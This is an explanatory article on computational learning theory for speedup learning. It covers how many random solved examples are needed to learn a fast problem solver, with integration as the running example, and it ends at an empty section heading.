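# Learning problem solvers from random solved examples: sample bounds, hypothesis-space size and running time

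## Background: problems, solvers and learning from random examples

Learning problem solvers from solved examples is a topic in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a program can learn from data and how much data and computing time it needs. A teacher supplies random problems with their solutions, and the learner must use them to construct a program that quickly solves most future problems of the same sort. The demand for speed sets the topic apart from most of machine learning, because in the standard cases a learner with unlimited time could solve every solvable problem without any examples.

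The usual illustration is integration in school calculus. Natarajan (1989), in *On Learning from Exercises*, observes that the definition of the problem and a table of standard integrals together contain all the information needed to solve an integration problem. Yet people who have both are slow until they have studied some worked examples and picked up heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try first). Similarly, people who have the instructions for Rubik's cube are slow to solve it until they have studied examples.

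### States, operators and solutions

Tadepalli and Natarajan, in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, use a table of seven integration rules:

1. constant factor: ∫ k f(x) dx → k ∫ f(x) dx
2. difference: ∫ (f(x) − g(x)) dx → ∫ f(x) dx − ∫ g(x) dx
3. sum: ∫ (f(x) + g(x)) dx → ∫ f(x) dx + ∫ g(x) dx
4. integration by parts: ∫ f(x) g(x) dx → g(x) ∫ f(x) dx − ∫ (g′(x) ∫ f(x) dx) dx
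5. power: ∫ xⁿ dx → xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)
6. sine: ∫ sin x dx → −cos x
7. cosine: ∫ cos x dx → sin x

Each rule is an *operator*, a procedure that turns one state into another. A *state* here is a mathematical expression, stored as a string of symbols. A *goal test* checks whether a state is solved, which for integration means that no integral sign remains. The set of states, the goal test and the operators make up a *problem domain*. A *problem* is a starting state, and its size n is the length of the string that encodes it.

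Rule 3 splits ∫ (sin x + x²) dx into ∫ sin x dx + ∫ x² dx, rule 6 turns the first part into −cos x, and rule 5 turns the second into x³/3. The list (3, 6, 5) is a *solution sequence* of length three. Once rule 3 has produced two integrals, the solver must also choose which one the next rule acts on. Tadepalli and Natarajan's integration program records where each rule is applied, but their general theory leaves this out for simplicity.

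A *problem solver* is a deterministic program that takes a problem and returns a solution sequence, or reports that it found none. Carrying out the steps in the sequence produces the final expression. The operators may be black boxes, so the solver can run rule 4 on an expression and see the result without a description of what rule 4 means. Planning programs of the 1980s and 1990s typically needed each operator written out as a logical formula, a requirement that Tadepalli and Natarajan deliberately drop.

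### Brute force and polynomial time

The table alone is enough to build one problem solver, *brute-force search*. In its breadth-first form, this solver applies every operator to the starting state, then to each of the resulting states, and so on until some state passes the goal test. It finds a shortest solution whenever a solution exists.

Searching for a solution can be slow because there are so many operator sequences to try. With k operators there are kᵈ sequences of length d. Seven rules give 343 sequences of length three, about 282 million of length ten and about 8 × 10¹⁶ of length twenty. Tadepalli and Natarajan's program had 39 operators, which give about 8 × 10¹⁵ sequences of length ten. Many sequences contain steps that change nothing, as when rule 6 is applied to an expression without a sine. A search that skips these and never visits a state twice will be faster, but in general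 still not fast enough. If the states are strings of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ of them, and the search may have to visit a large share.

A wrong step is also hard to recognise. On ∫ x sin x dx, integration by parts works well if the solver differentiates x and integrates sin x, which leaves −x cos x + ∫ cos x dx. If the solver instead integrates x and differentiates sin x, it gets ½x² sin x − ∫ ½x² cos x dx, which contains a harder integral than the original, and it can continue in that direction forever.

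A running time is *polynomial in n* if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, as with n² or 50n³. It is *exponential* if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, n³ steps for n = 100 take a thousandth of a second, while 2ⁿ steps take about 4 × 10¹³ years. Doubling the machine's speed lets the exponential program handle problems only one symbol longer in the same time, while the cubic program can handle problems about a quarter longer. A polynomial-time program that calls another one polynomially many times, on inputs of polynomial length, still runs in polynomial time, so a theorist can build a learner from such programs without redoing the running-time analysis.

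Polynomial time is a coarse dividing line between feasible and infeasible, since a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. Tadepalli and Natarajan accept this coarseness. They want a drop from exponential to polynomial time and set aside smaller improvements, such as from n³ to n². They also don't count faster hardware or routine compiler optimisation as learning. Earlier theories used measures such as the number of states a search visits, which they consider too fine-grained for a robust theory.

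In most domains of interest, even a cleverer program probably could not reach polynomial time from the table alone, without practice. Tadepalli and Natarajan note that problem solving without learning is NP-hard in most of these domains. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so a polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would yield polynomial-time methods for hundreds of other problems for which no one has found any. Kearns, Li and colleagues explain in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* that theorists therefore treat NP-hardness as evidence of intractability. It is not proof, because whether such a method exists is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

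### Learning something new and learning to go faster

If a program can already solve every solvable integral given enough time, it is not obvious that getting faster counts as learning. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of learning. Following the AI pioneer Allen Newell, Dietterich describes a program's knowledge purely by how it would behave with unlimited computing time before each action. *Knowledge-level learning* changes this description, while *symbol-level learning* improves the program's performance without changing the description.

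ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning to classify objects, learns at the knowledge level. After one training example, a small red square labelled "pretty", it classifies everything as pretty, including a large black circle. After a second example, a large black square labelled "ugly", it classifies by colour, so it now classifies the black circle as ugly. More computation on the first example alone would not have produced the second classification. In this kind of learning, called *concept learning*, the examples supply information that the learner lacks.

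LEX, a program from the early 1980s that learned symbolic integration, is a different case. It started with the operators but no guidance on when to use them, so it searched breadth first. Through practice it learned heuristics that made it faster. With unlimited time, it would have given the same answers before and after training, so Dietterich classifies it as a symbol-level learner. This kind of learning is commonly called *speedup learning*.

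However, the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Dietterich also considers the heuristics of LEX as a separate program, which takes training cases as input and outputs judgements on whether a given operator is advisable in a given state. It can make these judgements only after training, so it learns at the knowledge level. Speedup learning in a whole system may therefore be concept learning in one of its parts, which suggests that results about learning concepts can carry over to learning solvers. Tadepalli and Natarajan use this idea by splitting a typical solver into a fixed interpreter and control knowledge, so that only the control knowledge has to be learned.

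No solver has unlimited time, and an integral that takes 10¹⁶ steps to find is out of reach. In practice, then, LEX could do more after training than before. The distinction still matters because it affects what the examples are for. In speedup learning, the examples add nothing that the learner could not in principle work out, so it may seem puzzling that they are needed.

Natarajan (1987), in *Two New Frameworks for Learning*, resolves the puzzle with a small construction. Each Boolean formula (a formula of true-or-false variables joined by *and*, *or* and *not*) defines one problem domain. The domain has two operators, one that writes a 0 into a string and one that writes a 1. Its goal test accepts the string when the digits, read as values of the variables, make the formula true. The learner has the complete specification, including the formula, but to build a solver from it, the learner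 must find values that satisfy the formula, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. A single solved example makes the task trivial, because the solution contains satisfying values and the same values solve every other problem in the domain. An example can therefore save an exponential amount of computing even when it adds no information to the specification.

### Probably approximately correct learning

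Earlier research had established how many examples are enough to learn a concept. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) sought a learner that takes random examples of an unknown concept and, in a polynomial number of steps, constructs a program that almost always recognises the concept. This approach later became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

Valiant explains the central idea with an urn containing a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw enough marbles to see the types that make up all but 1 percent of the urn. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws suffice, whatever the proportions, where h = 100 represents both the 1 percent that may remain unseen and the 1 percent risk of failure. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. As long as the unseen types fill at least 1 percent of the urn, each draw has at least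 a one in a hundred chance of producing a new type, so 2,900 such draws would very likely produce all ten. The sample may still miss a rare type, but this does little harm because a type that is rare in the sample is also rare in later draws.

The urn problem allows for two kinds of failure, which Kearns and colleagues illustrate with a learner that must tell lions from other animals. The learner looks for attributes that all lions share. It starts with a list of every attribute and its negation, and removes any that a lion in the sample contradicts. The first lion removes "has wings" and the first lioness removes "has a mane". Suppose midget lions exist but are so rare that the sample contains none. The learner keeps "is large" on its list and misclassifies midget lions, but this causes few mistakes because they rarely appear. The *error parameter* ε limits this kind of failure. It is the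 largest acceptable probability of a mistake on a new random case. Now suppose that, by bad luck, every lion in the sample came from a circus and could walk on two legs. The learner keeps "can walk on two legs" on its list and misclassifies most lions. More examples make such a sample less likely but can't rule it out, and the *confidence parameter* δ is the largest acceptable probability of drawing one. Valiant's original definition used a single number, h, for both parameters for brevity.

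With n attributes, (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln 1/δ) lions suffice. For ten attributes and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,060, which seems like a lot for such a simple rule. In practice, the first few lions would eliminate most irrelevant attributes, but the bound is large because it holds for every possible distribution of lions. It is also polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, as the definition of PAC learning requires, so the number of lions needed doesn't grow exponentially with more attributes or a stricter standard of accuracy. Higher confidence requires especially few extra lions, since δ appears only inside a logarithm.

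The distribution can be unknown, but it must be the same for the training examples and the test problems. The theory gives no guarantee for a student who practises on powers of x and is then tested on trigonometric functions.

For problem solving, each random example is a problem paired with the teacher's solution, and "approximately correct" means that the learned solver fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems. The formal definition also includes a limit on running time.

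### From LEX to language models

The experiments came well before the theory. After each integral it solved, LEX reviewed the successful sequence of operators, collected cases where a given operator should or should not have been applied, and generalised them into a heuristic for that operator. SOAR (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985, *Chunking in Soar*) was meant as an architecture for general intelligence. When its stored rules did not determine the next step, it set up a subgoal, found an answer by search, and stored the result as a new rule, or *chunk*, for use in similar situations. According to *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995), Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived PRODIGY to test ideas about what learning could contribute to planning. It learned rules to guide its search from failures and conflicts between goals as well as from solutions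 (Minton and Carbonell, *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*). These systems often worked, but there was no general guarantee that they would, and Tadepalli and Natarajan point to experiments in which a solver was much slower after learning than before.

Natarajan's 1987 paper was, to its author's knowledge, the first formal account of learning in which examples serve only to save computation. The 1989 paper extended the account to exercises, unsolved problems that the learner works through from easiest to hardest. Tadepalli and Natarajan's 1996 synthesis covered two forms of learned knowledge with a single definition: rules for when to apply an operator, and stored sequences of operators.

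Since 2025 theorists have returned to a closely related problem because of language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and often write out intermediate steps before they answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must find a single rule for choosing the next token. Applying the rule repeatedly to a question generates a chain of steps, and the last token is the answer. The next-token rule corresponds to control knowledge in the older setting, and the written steps correspond to a solution sequence. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examines how the number of examples needed grows with the length of the chain, both when the learner sees the steps and when it sees only the answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (November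 2026) uses the same learning model and traces it back to Valiant.

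## What it means to learn a problem solver

Tadepalli and Natarajan define learning through an exchange between a teacher and a learner. The learner first receives a specification of the problem domain, consisting of programs for the goal test and the operators. The teacher then picks a problem solver f and a probability distribution P over problems, both unknown to the learner. The learner can request random problems with f's solutions, and from these it must build a program f′ that usually gives the same solutions as f.

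The exact statement involves a hypothesis space F and a family M of domains that share the same states, which they call a *meta-domain*. An algorithm A is a *speedup learning algorithm* for M in F if it meets four conditions for every domain D in M, every distribution P and every target problem solver f in F:

1. A takes as input the specification of D, the maximum problem size n, the error parameter ε and the confidence parameter δ.
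2. A may request solved examples (x, f(x)), where x is a random problem from P. The number of requests is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of A's input. A's running time is at most polynomial in these quantities and in t, an upper bound on the time that the programs in the specification take on inputs of size n.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, A outputs a program f′ such that the problems in the *error set* Δ have a total probability of at most ε, where Δ = {x : f′(x) ≠ f(x) and f(x) ≠ ⊥}. The symbol ⊥ is a solver's report that it found no solution.
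4. For some fixed polynomial R, the running time of f′ is at most R(n, L, t, 1/ε, 1/δ), where L is the maximum solution length.

### Inputs and limits

The conditions have to hold for every domain and every target solver because a single case would be trivial. For one known domain and one known teacher, a programmer could write the solver by hand, and a learner that printed it without looking at any examples would meet the conditions. The hypothesis space F determines which teachers A must be able to learn from. A larger F covers more teachers but requires more examples.

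In this definition, every state is a string of n binary digits, and every operator turns one string into another. So n must be large enough to encode the longest expression anywhere in a solution. For example, integration by parts turns ∫ x sin x dx into −x cos x + ∫ cos x dx, which is longer than the original problem.

The second condition limits both examples and time. With unlimited examples, A could store the answers to nearly every problem. It could also compare every solver in F with the examples if time were unlimited, even if F contained exponentially many. The condition allows for t because the operators are black boxes. Learning can't make an operator faster to apply, so the definition in effect limits the number of applications.

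The second condition omits the length of the solutions, although A needs time to read them. Natarajan's 1989 definition and the first theorem in the 1996 paper both allow for this length, so the condition is presumably meant to as well.

The fourth condition includes L because a solver needs time to write its solution down. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so no program can list them in time polynomial in n. The learned solver must therefore be fast relative to the length of its answers. It may also take longer when ε and δ are smaller, for instance because it has more learned material to search. Tadepalli and Natarajan want learning to improve on brute-force search, but the condition requires only polynomial running time, so a learned solver could meet it without any speedup in a domain where brute force is already polynomial.

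### Which answers count as errors

The third condition compares f′ with the teacher's solver, and it treats the possible outcomes as follows:

| Teacher's solver f | Learned solver f′ | In the error set Δ? |
|---|---|---|
| finds a solution | gives the same solution | no |
| finds a solution | gives a different solution that also works | yes |
| finds a solution | gives a sequence that does not work | yes |
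| finds a solution | reports that it found none | yes |
| reports that it found none | gives any output at all | no |

As an example of the second row, take ∫ (sin x + x²) dx. Suppose the teacher's solution is (3, 6, 5), which splits the sum, then integrates sin x, then x². If the learned solver integrates x² first, its solution is (3, 5, 6). The problem belongs to Δ even though both solutions end at −cos x + x³/3.

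This makes the guarantee stronger than a user needs. Δ includes every problem that the teacher can solve and the learned solver can't, so such failures have a total probability of at most ε. The strictness also simplifies the theory, because the learner has a single unknown function to copy and can test any candidate solver against the teacher's answers. However, a learner can solve every problem and still have an error of 100 percent if its solutions all differ from the teacher's. Tadepalli and Natarajan also scored their integration program by exact match with the teacher, which they acknowledge is a conservative measure.

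The last row of the table allows the learned solver to return nonsense on a problem that the teacher can't solve. The solver can easily avoid doing so by carrying out its own solution and running the goal test on the result. A useless solver can also sometimes pass, because the definition measures ε as a share of all problems, including those the teacher can't solve. If the teacher solves only 5 percent of random problems and ε is 0.05, a program that always reports failure satisfies the third condition. The error parameter therefore has to be well below the share of problems that the teacher solves. Natarajan's 1987 definition avoids this difficulty by drawing examples only from solvable problems.

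A learned solver can outperform its teacher. *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) trained a small language model to choose the next integration rule and the part of the expression to apply it to, while a separate program carried out the rule. Most of the training solutions came from SymPy, an open-source algebra program. On 10,000 new integrals, the trained system solved 87.3 percent and SymPy 83.3 percent, although SymPy had 120 seconds per integral and the trained system only 10. The trained system also examined about half as many expressions per solved integral as SymPy.

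If SymPy is the teacher, none of this counts as success under the definition. Integrals that SymPy can't solve are outside Δ, and a solution that takes a different route from SymPy's is an error. However, SymPy was not quite the only teacher, because Ünsal and colleagues also built new training solutions by putting an integration-by-parts step in front of known ones. This may account for some of the system's lead.

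### Why the learner needs examples

A learner may need solved examples even when it has the complete specification. Natarajan's 1987 construction shows why by hiding a Boolean formula in the goal test.

A state in this construction is a string of binary digits with a marker somewhere in it, written here as a dot. One operator replaces the digit to the right of the dot with 0 and moves the dot past it. The other does the same with 1. The goal test accepts a string if the dot has reached the right end and the digits make the formula true. Take the formula

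(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

From the starting state •000, writing 1, 0 and 1 gives

•000 → 1•00 → 10•0 → 101•

The goal test accepts the last state because a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 makes the formula true. The same three operators solve •110 and every other problem that starts with the dot at the left end, since they overwrite whatever digits were there. They don't solve 1•00. The first two steps lead to 110•, which makes the formula false, and the third step has no digit left to change. The example therefore works only if all problems start with the dot at the left end.

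Every satisfiable formula of this kind therefore has a very fast solver, which writes down n fixed digits. Finding those digits is hard. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. A cleverer way of building solvers wouldn't help, because any method that built a fast, correct solver from the specification in polynomial time would also solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. We could run the solver on •00…0 and read off values that satisfy the formula.

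One solved example supplies the digits. For solving the problems, this only saves computation, but under the 1996 definition it also adds information. The formula above has a second solution, 010, and a learner without examples can't determine whether the teacher writes 101 or 010, however long it computes. If it picks the wrong one, it solves every problem, but the definition counts all its answers as wrong.

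Tadepalli and Natarajan note that examples also carry information about the distribution, which the learner can use to decide which rules or stored sequences are worth having. They contrast their approach with two programs from the early 1990s. DYNAMIC, by Perez and Etzioni, used training problems only to get this information. Etzioni's earlier STATIC used no examples and derived its rules by analysing the domain. It depended on finding short proofs that an operator is always good or always bad in certain states. So a learner can do without solved examples in some domains, but the hidden-formula construction rules out a general method for doing so unless P = NP.

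### The earlier definition without a hypothesis space

The hypothesis space was added later. In the 1987 report and the 1988 conference version by Natarajan and Tadepalli, the learner may output any sufficiently fast program, and the program errs only on problems it fails to solve. Under this definition, which is closer to what a user wants from a solver, (3, 6, 5) and (3, 5, 6) are both correct, as are 101 and 010.

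However, the number of candidates determines how many examples are enough, and without a hypothesis space there are no candidates to count. Natarajan therefore had to add a restriction at the next step. The accompanying theorem assumes a limited family of sets that can describe, for each operator, the states from which it leads towards a solution, and the learner picks its sets from that family.

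The early versions also handle running time differently. The 1987 definition compares the solvers that the learner produces for two problem sizes, l and a smaller m. The solver for size l may take at most (l/m)ᵏ times as long as the solver for size m, where k depends only on the domain. Doubling the problem size can therefore multiply the running time by at most 2ᵏ. The 1996 definition replaces this relative limit with the single polynomial R.

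*A Formalization of Explanation-Based Macro-Operator Learning* (Tadepalli, 1991) tied the learner to a hypothesis space, and the 1996 paper kept this change. It requires the teacher's solutions to agree with a single solver in F. In the 1989 version, the teacher must always give a shortest solution, but it chooses at random when several operators could begin one. It may therefore give different solutions to the same problem, which the 1996 definition forbids. However, the 1996 teacher can give long and clumsy solutions.

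### Where the examples come from

A human or a search program can be the teacher, as long as F contains a solver that gives the same solution as the teacher on every problem. A person who solves the same integral by substitution one time and by parts the next doesn't qualify. Breadth-first search with a fixed order of operators is consistent, but F may not contain a fast solver that matches its solutions.

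The definition also doesn't count the teacher's effort. Each request counts as one step, however long the teacher takes to solve the problem. In the hidden-formula construction, someone still has to find the digits that satisfy the formula. The learner's polynomial running time therefore doesn't include all the work of producing a solver, unless the solutions already exist or are easy to find.

Solved examples are sometimes easy to generate, because one can work backwards from the answer. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Lample and Charton trained neural networks to write down integrals without listing the rules used. To make some of their training data, they generated random functions and differentiated them, so that each derivative was a problem whose answer they already knew. They made other data forwards, by giving random functions to SymPy and keeping those it could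 integrate.

The two methods produce different distributions of problems, and each network did well only on problems from the method used to train it. The network trained on backward data solved 99.7 percent of new backward problems but 27.5 percent of forward ones, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. The network trained on forward data solved 96.2 percent of new forward problems but 17.2 percent of backward ones. In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any of 50 attempts was correct. Answers in the backward data tend to be shorter than the problems, and the network trained on it had learned this pattern. A network trained on both kinds of data, along with a third set based on integration by parts, solved 94.3 percent of forward problems and 99.7 percent of backward ones.

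The learning guarantee is consistent with all of these results, since it covers only test problems from the distribution that supplied the examples. A solver that meets it could score zero on a different distribution. The solver may also lack a technique that the training distribution rarely or never requires. If no problem in the distribution requires integration by parts, the solver may be unable to do it and still make no errors. If 1 percent of problems require it, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of not including any. With ε = 0.05, a solver with this gap can still meet the definition, but one that lacks a technique needed for more than 5 percent of problems cannot.

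Changes that look minor to a person can also matter. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021), by Welleck and colleagues, tested an integrator of Lample and Charton's kind and found that its nearly perfect accuracy did not hold on slightly altered problems or new combinations of familiar ones. In a comparison by Ünsal and colleagues, it failed on 20.7 percent of integrals of the form k₁ cos(k₂x), even with ten attempts each, while AlphaIntegrator solved them all with five. They attribute the difference to the older network having to learn the arithmetic, whereas AlphaIntegrator only chooses a rule and leaves the arithmetic to a program that handles any coefficients. Learning control knowledge for fixed operators has the same advantage. The protection is incomplete, though, since AlphaIntegrator still failed on 14.1 percent of integrals of the form k₁ tan(k₂x).

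Researchers who train programs to speed up algebra software also face the question of how well random problems represent real ones, which *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) lists as unanswered. The survey reports that programs trained on random polynomials to order the steps of Buchberger's algorithm, a standard method for simplifying systems of equations, also worked on "close" distributions. In the related task of choosing the order in which to process variables, learned programs had a clear lead on random problems but a smaller one on a collection that included real applications.

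Theorists have proposed ways to handle a change of distribution for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two of them, both of which give the learner unlabelled test cases. In PQ learning the classifier may decline to answer individual cases that look unfamiliar, while in TDS learning the learner may reject the whole test set. A problem solver has a simpler safeguard, because checking each answer with the goal test prevents wrong answers from passing as solutions. The test doesn't show how often the solver will fail on a new distribution.

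Training and testing on different distributions can even be an advantage. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of Boolean functions are learnable from a well-chosen training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. Its model is close to the setting here because it also requires the learned function to be fast to evaluate. Textbook writers similarly choose exercises to practise particular techniques, whatever problems readers will meet later. The 1996 definition doesn't allow different distributions, since it draws both the examples and the test problems from P.

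### Problems larger than n

The guarantee also covers only problems up to size n. Two solvers can agree on every problem up to that size and disagree on every larger one, so examples of size n or less can't distinguish them. The definition doesn't favour the solver that also works on larger problems.

The learner doesn't have to know n in advance. Tadepalli and Natarajan suggest starting with a guess of 1 and doubling it until it passes a check on a large enough batch of random problems. If the longest problem has 70 symbols, seven doublings are enough, since they bring the guess to 128. The check may miss long problems that are rare, but if more than 5 percent of problems exceed the current guess, a batch of 100 has less than a 0.6 percent chance of containing none of them.

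In Natarajan's 1989 paper, the learner estimates the size without doubling. It draws 3h ln(3h) solved examples, where h is the inverse of the acceptable error, and uses the length of the longest expression in any of the solutions as its estimate. For h = 20, that is about 246 examples, and with probability at least 59/60, at most one problem in 60 will need longer expressions. The learner gives up on those problems and counts them towards its permitted error.

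Generalizing beyond n requires further assumptions. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) considers functions that answer yes or no for strings of any length. The learner sees the correct answer for every string up to some length N, has unlimited computing time, and picks the simplest function that fits. The paper studies how large N must be for this function to be right on all longer strings. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. With c states, N = 2c − 2 is enough, so strings of up to 18 symbols are enough for ten states. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested expressions such as formulas with brackets, no computable bound exists. If one did, a program could decide whether two grammars describe the same strings by comparing them up to length N, but that problem is undecidable.

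*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves the same negative result for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The result applies to networks with two or more layers in which some of the arithmetic becomes more precise as the input gets longer. If the precision is fixed, there is a bound on how long the training strings must be, but it grows exponentially with the size of the function's description, and in the worst case the learner needs strings that long. The paper also cites experiments from 2021 in which networks trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, at any size from 50 million to 3 billion parameters, but training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones.

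## How the number of candidate solvers sets the number of examples

Each solved example lets the learner discard every solver in its hypothesis space F that answers differently from the teacher. A larger space contains more bad solvers that could match the teacher by luck, so the learner needs more examples to eliminate them. The number of examples needed depends on the *log-cardinality* of the space, log₂ |F_n|, where |F_n| is the number of distinct solvers in F when only problems of size up to n are considered. Tadepalli and Natarajan call this quantity the l-dimension. It is the number of bits needed to give each of these solvers its own binary name.

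Their first theorem covers hypothesis spaces of polynomial-time solvers whose log-cardinality is polynomial in n. In such a space, the learner has enough examples if their number m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |F_n| + ln(1/δ)).

The learner may output any solver in F that is consistent with all the solved examples, provided it finds one in polynomial time. The log-cardinality times ln 2 (about 0.693) equals ln |F_n|.

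The bound comes from the theory of concept learning. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) and *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues) both give short proofs of it for hypotheses with yes/no answers. The proofs use only the fact that a hypothesis either matches the teacher on an example or doesn't, so they also work when the answers are whole solution sequences.

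### The proof

A solver in F_n is *bad* if its error set has total probability greater than ε. The proof shows that probably no bad solver is consistent with all m examples.

1. **One bad solver, one example.** A bad solver disagrees with the teacher on problems with a total probability above ε. It therefore matches the teacher on a random problem with probability less than 1 − ε. This step requires the examples to come from the same distribution that defines the error.
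2. **One bad solver, m examples.** If the draws are *independent*, the probabilities multiply, and the bad solver matches the teacher on all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. **All bad solvers.** The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |F_n| bad solvers, so the probability that any of them is consistent is at most |F_n|(1 − ε)ᵐ. This step requires a *finite* space.
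4. **Solving for m.** Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), the probability in step 3 is at most |F_n| e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives εm ≥ ln |F_n| + ln(1/δ), which is the bound.
5. **The output.** With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent solver now has an error of at most ε. At least one consistent solver exists because the *target is in the space*. The learner's *output is consistent*, so its error is at most ε.

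The bound can fail completely if the examples are not independent. Suppose the teacher draws one problem at random and presents it m times. A bad solver that solves this problem passes all m tests, so its probability of survival can be almost 1 − ε however large m is. A textbook chapter with fifty nearly identical exercises is a milder case, since it provides less evidence than fifty independent examples.

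The bound holds whichever consistent solver the learner chooses, even the worst one, so the learner needs no information about which solvers are plausible. It still has to find a consistent solver, which can take far more computing time than reading the examples.

Step 3 can overcount. If two bad solvers differ only on one rare problem, they nearly always survive or fail together, yet the sum includes both. Blumer and colleagues give the example of yes/no functions that compare a weighted sum of n binary inputs with a threshold. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) and at most 2^(n²) such functions, so counting them gives a bound that grows as n². Their bound based on a different measure, the VC dimension, grows only in proportion to n but has larger constants. For ε = δ = 0.05, it is smaller than the counting bound only when n is at least 94.

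### Rules and lookup tables

For example, a domain might have five operators and 20 yes/no features that describe each state. In integration, a feature might be "contains a product" or "contains a sine". The solver has one condition for each operator. It checks the conditions in a fixed order and applies the first operator whose condition holds. Each condition is a conjunction, such as "contains a product and does not contain a sine". A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so each operator has 3²⁰ possible conditions, or about 3.5 billion.

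With five operators, there are at most 3¹⁰⁰ solvers, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The natural logarithm of this number is 109.9, and the log-cardinality is about 158.5 bits. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is

(109.9 + 3.0)/0.05 ≈ 2,258 examples.

So few examples are enough for so many solvers because the probability that a bad solver matches the teacher on every example shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. A solver that errs on 5 percent of problems has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹ of matching the teacher on all of 2,258 random problems. Even among 5 × 10⁴⁷ such solvers, it is unlikely that any would match on all of them.

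Suppose the learner instead fills in a table that lists the first move for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, with no restriction on the entries. There are 5 to the power 1,048,576 such tables. The logarithm of that number is about 1.69 million, so the bound is about 33.8 million examples, or 32 times the number of states.

This figure is pessimistic. If all states were equally likely and each example filled in one entry, about 3.1 million random draws would leave only 5 percent of the table empty. But the learner would still need millions of examples, because a table entry, unlike a rule, gives no information about states the learner has not seen.

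The difference widens as the number of features grows:

| Hypothesis space | Bound with 20 features | Bound with 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| five conjunctions | 2,258 | 4,455 |
| table of first moves | 33.8 million | 35 trillion |

Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the bound for rules, even though it raises the number of states from a million to a trillion. The logarithm of the number of rules grows linearly with the number of features, while the logarithm of the number of tables grows exponentially. The tables therefore don't satisfy the theorem's polynomial condition, and the converse result shows that no learner can learn them from polynomially many examples.

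As with the lions, improving accuracy takes many more examples than improving confidence, because m grows as 1/ε but only as ln(1/δ). For the conjunctions, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by five, to 11,286. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only 216 examples, for a total of 2,474. Each extra batch of examples cuts the chance of an unlucky sample by a fixed factor, so a modest number of batches makes it tiny. But to confirm that errors are rarer, the learner needs enough examples for the rarer errors to show up.

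### Bits of description and Occam's razor

If every solver in F has a b-bit description in some fixed language, F contains at most 2ᵇ solvers, so its log-cardinality is at most b, whatever the solvers do. Each additional bit adds (ln 2)/ε examples to the bound, or about 14 when ε = 0.05.

Only the part of the description that distinguishes one solver from another counts toward the log-cardinality. The interpreter that reads the conditions and applies the operators is the same for every candidate, so it adds nothing. The description language must also be fixed before the learner sees the examples. Otherwise the learner could build a huge table to fit the sample and then choose a language that gives the table a one-bit description.

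Blumer and colleagues connect description length with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that explains the data. Finding the simplest hypothesis is sometimes NP-hard, but their *Occam's razor* (1987) proves that a polynomial-time method for finding a nearly minimal consistent hypothesis is enough for polynomial-time learning.

Their later paper allows the hypothesis to grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. Suppose the target has a description of s bits. From m examples, the learner produces a consistent hypothesis of at most p(s)mᵃ bits, where p is a polynomial and a is a constant below 1. The learner is then choosing from at most about 2^(p(s)mᵃ) hypotheses, so the sample is large enough when

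m ≥ (1/ε)(p(s)mᵃ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

Since mᵃ grows more slowly than m, some m satisfies this condition. For example, if the hypothesis has at most 10√m bits and ε = δ = 0.05, about 19,300 examples are enough, which limits the hypothesis to about 1,400 bits. If a learner memorises its examples, a = 1 and its hypothesis grows as fast as the sample, so collecting more examples may never satisfy the condition. In this sense, a learner must compress its examples to learn from them.

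Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, objects to treating sample bounds as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* points out that the early papers and influential textbooks could easily give the impression that the mathematics is meant to justify the principle.

The objection is sound, because the proof uses only the number of hypotheses, not their simplicity. A space of 1,000 long and convoluted programs has a log-cardinality of about 10 bits, so 199 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. Short descriptions help only because there are few of them. The theorem separately assumes that one of the hypotheses fits the teacher, by placing the target in the space.

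### Giving some solvers more weight

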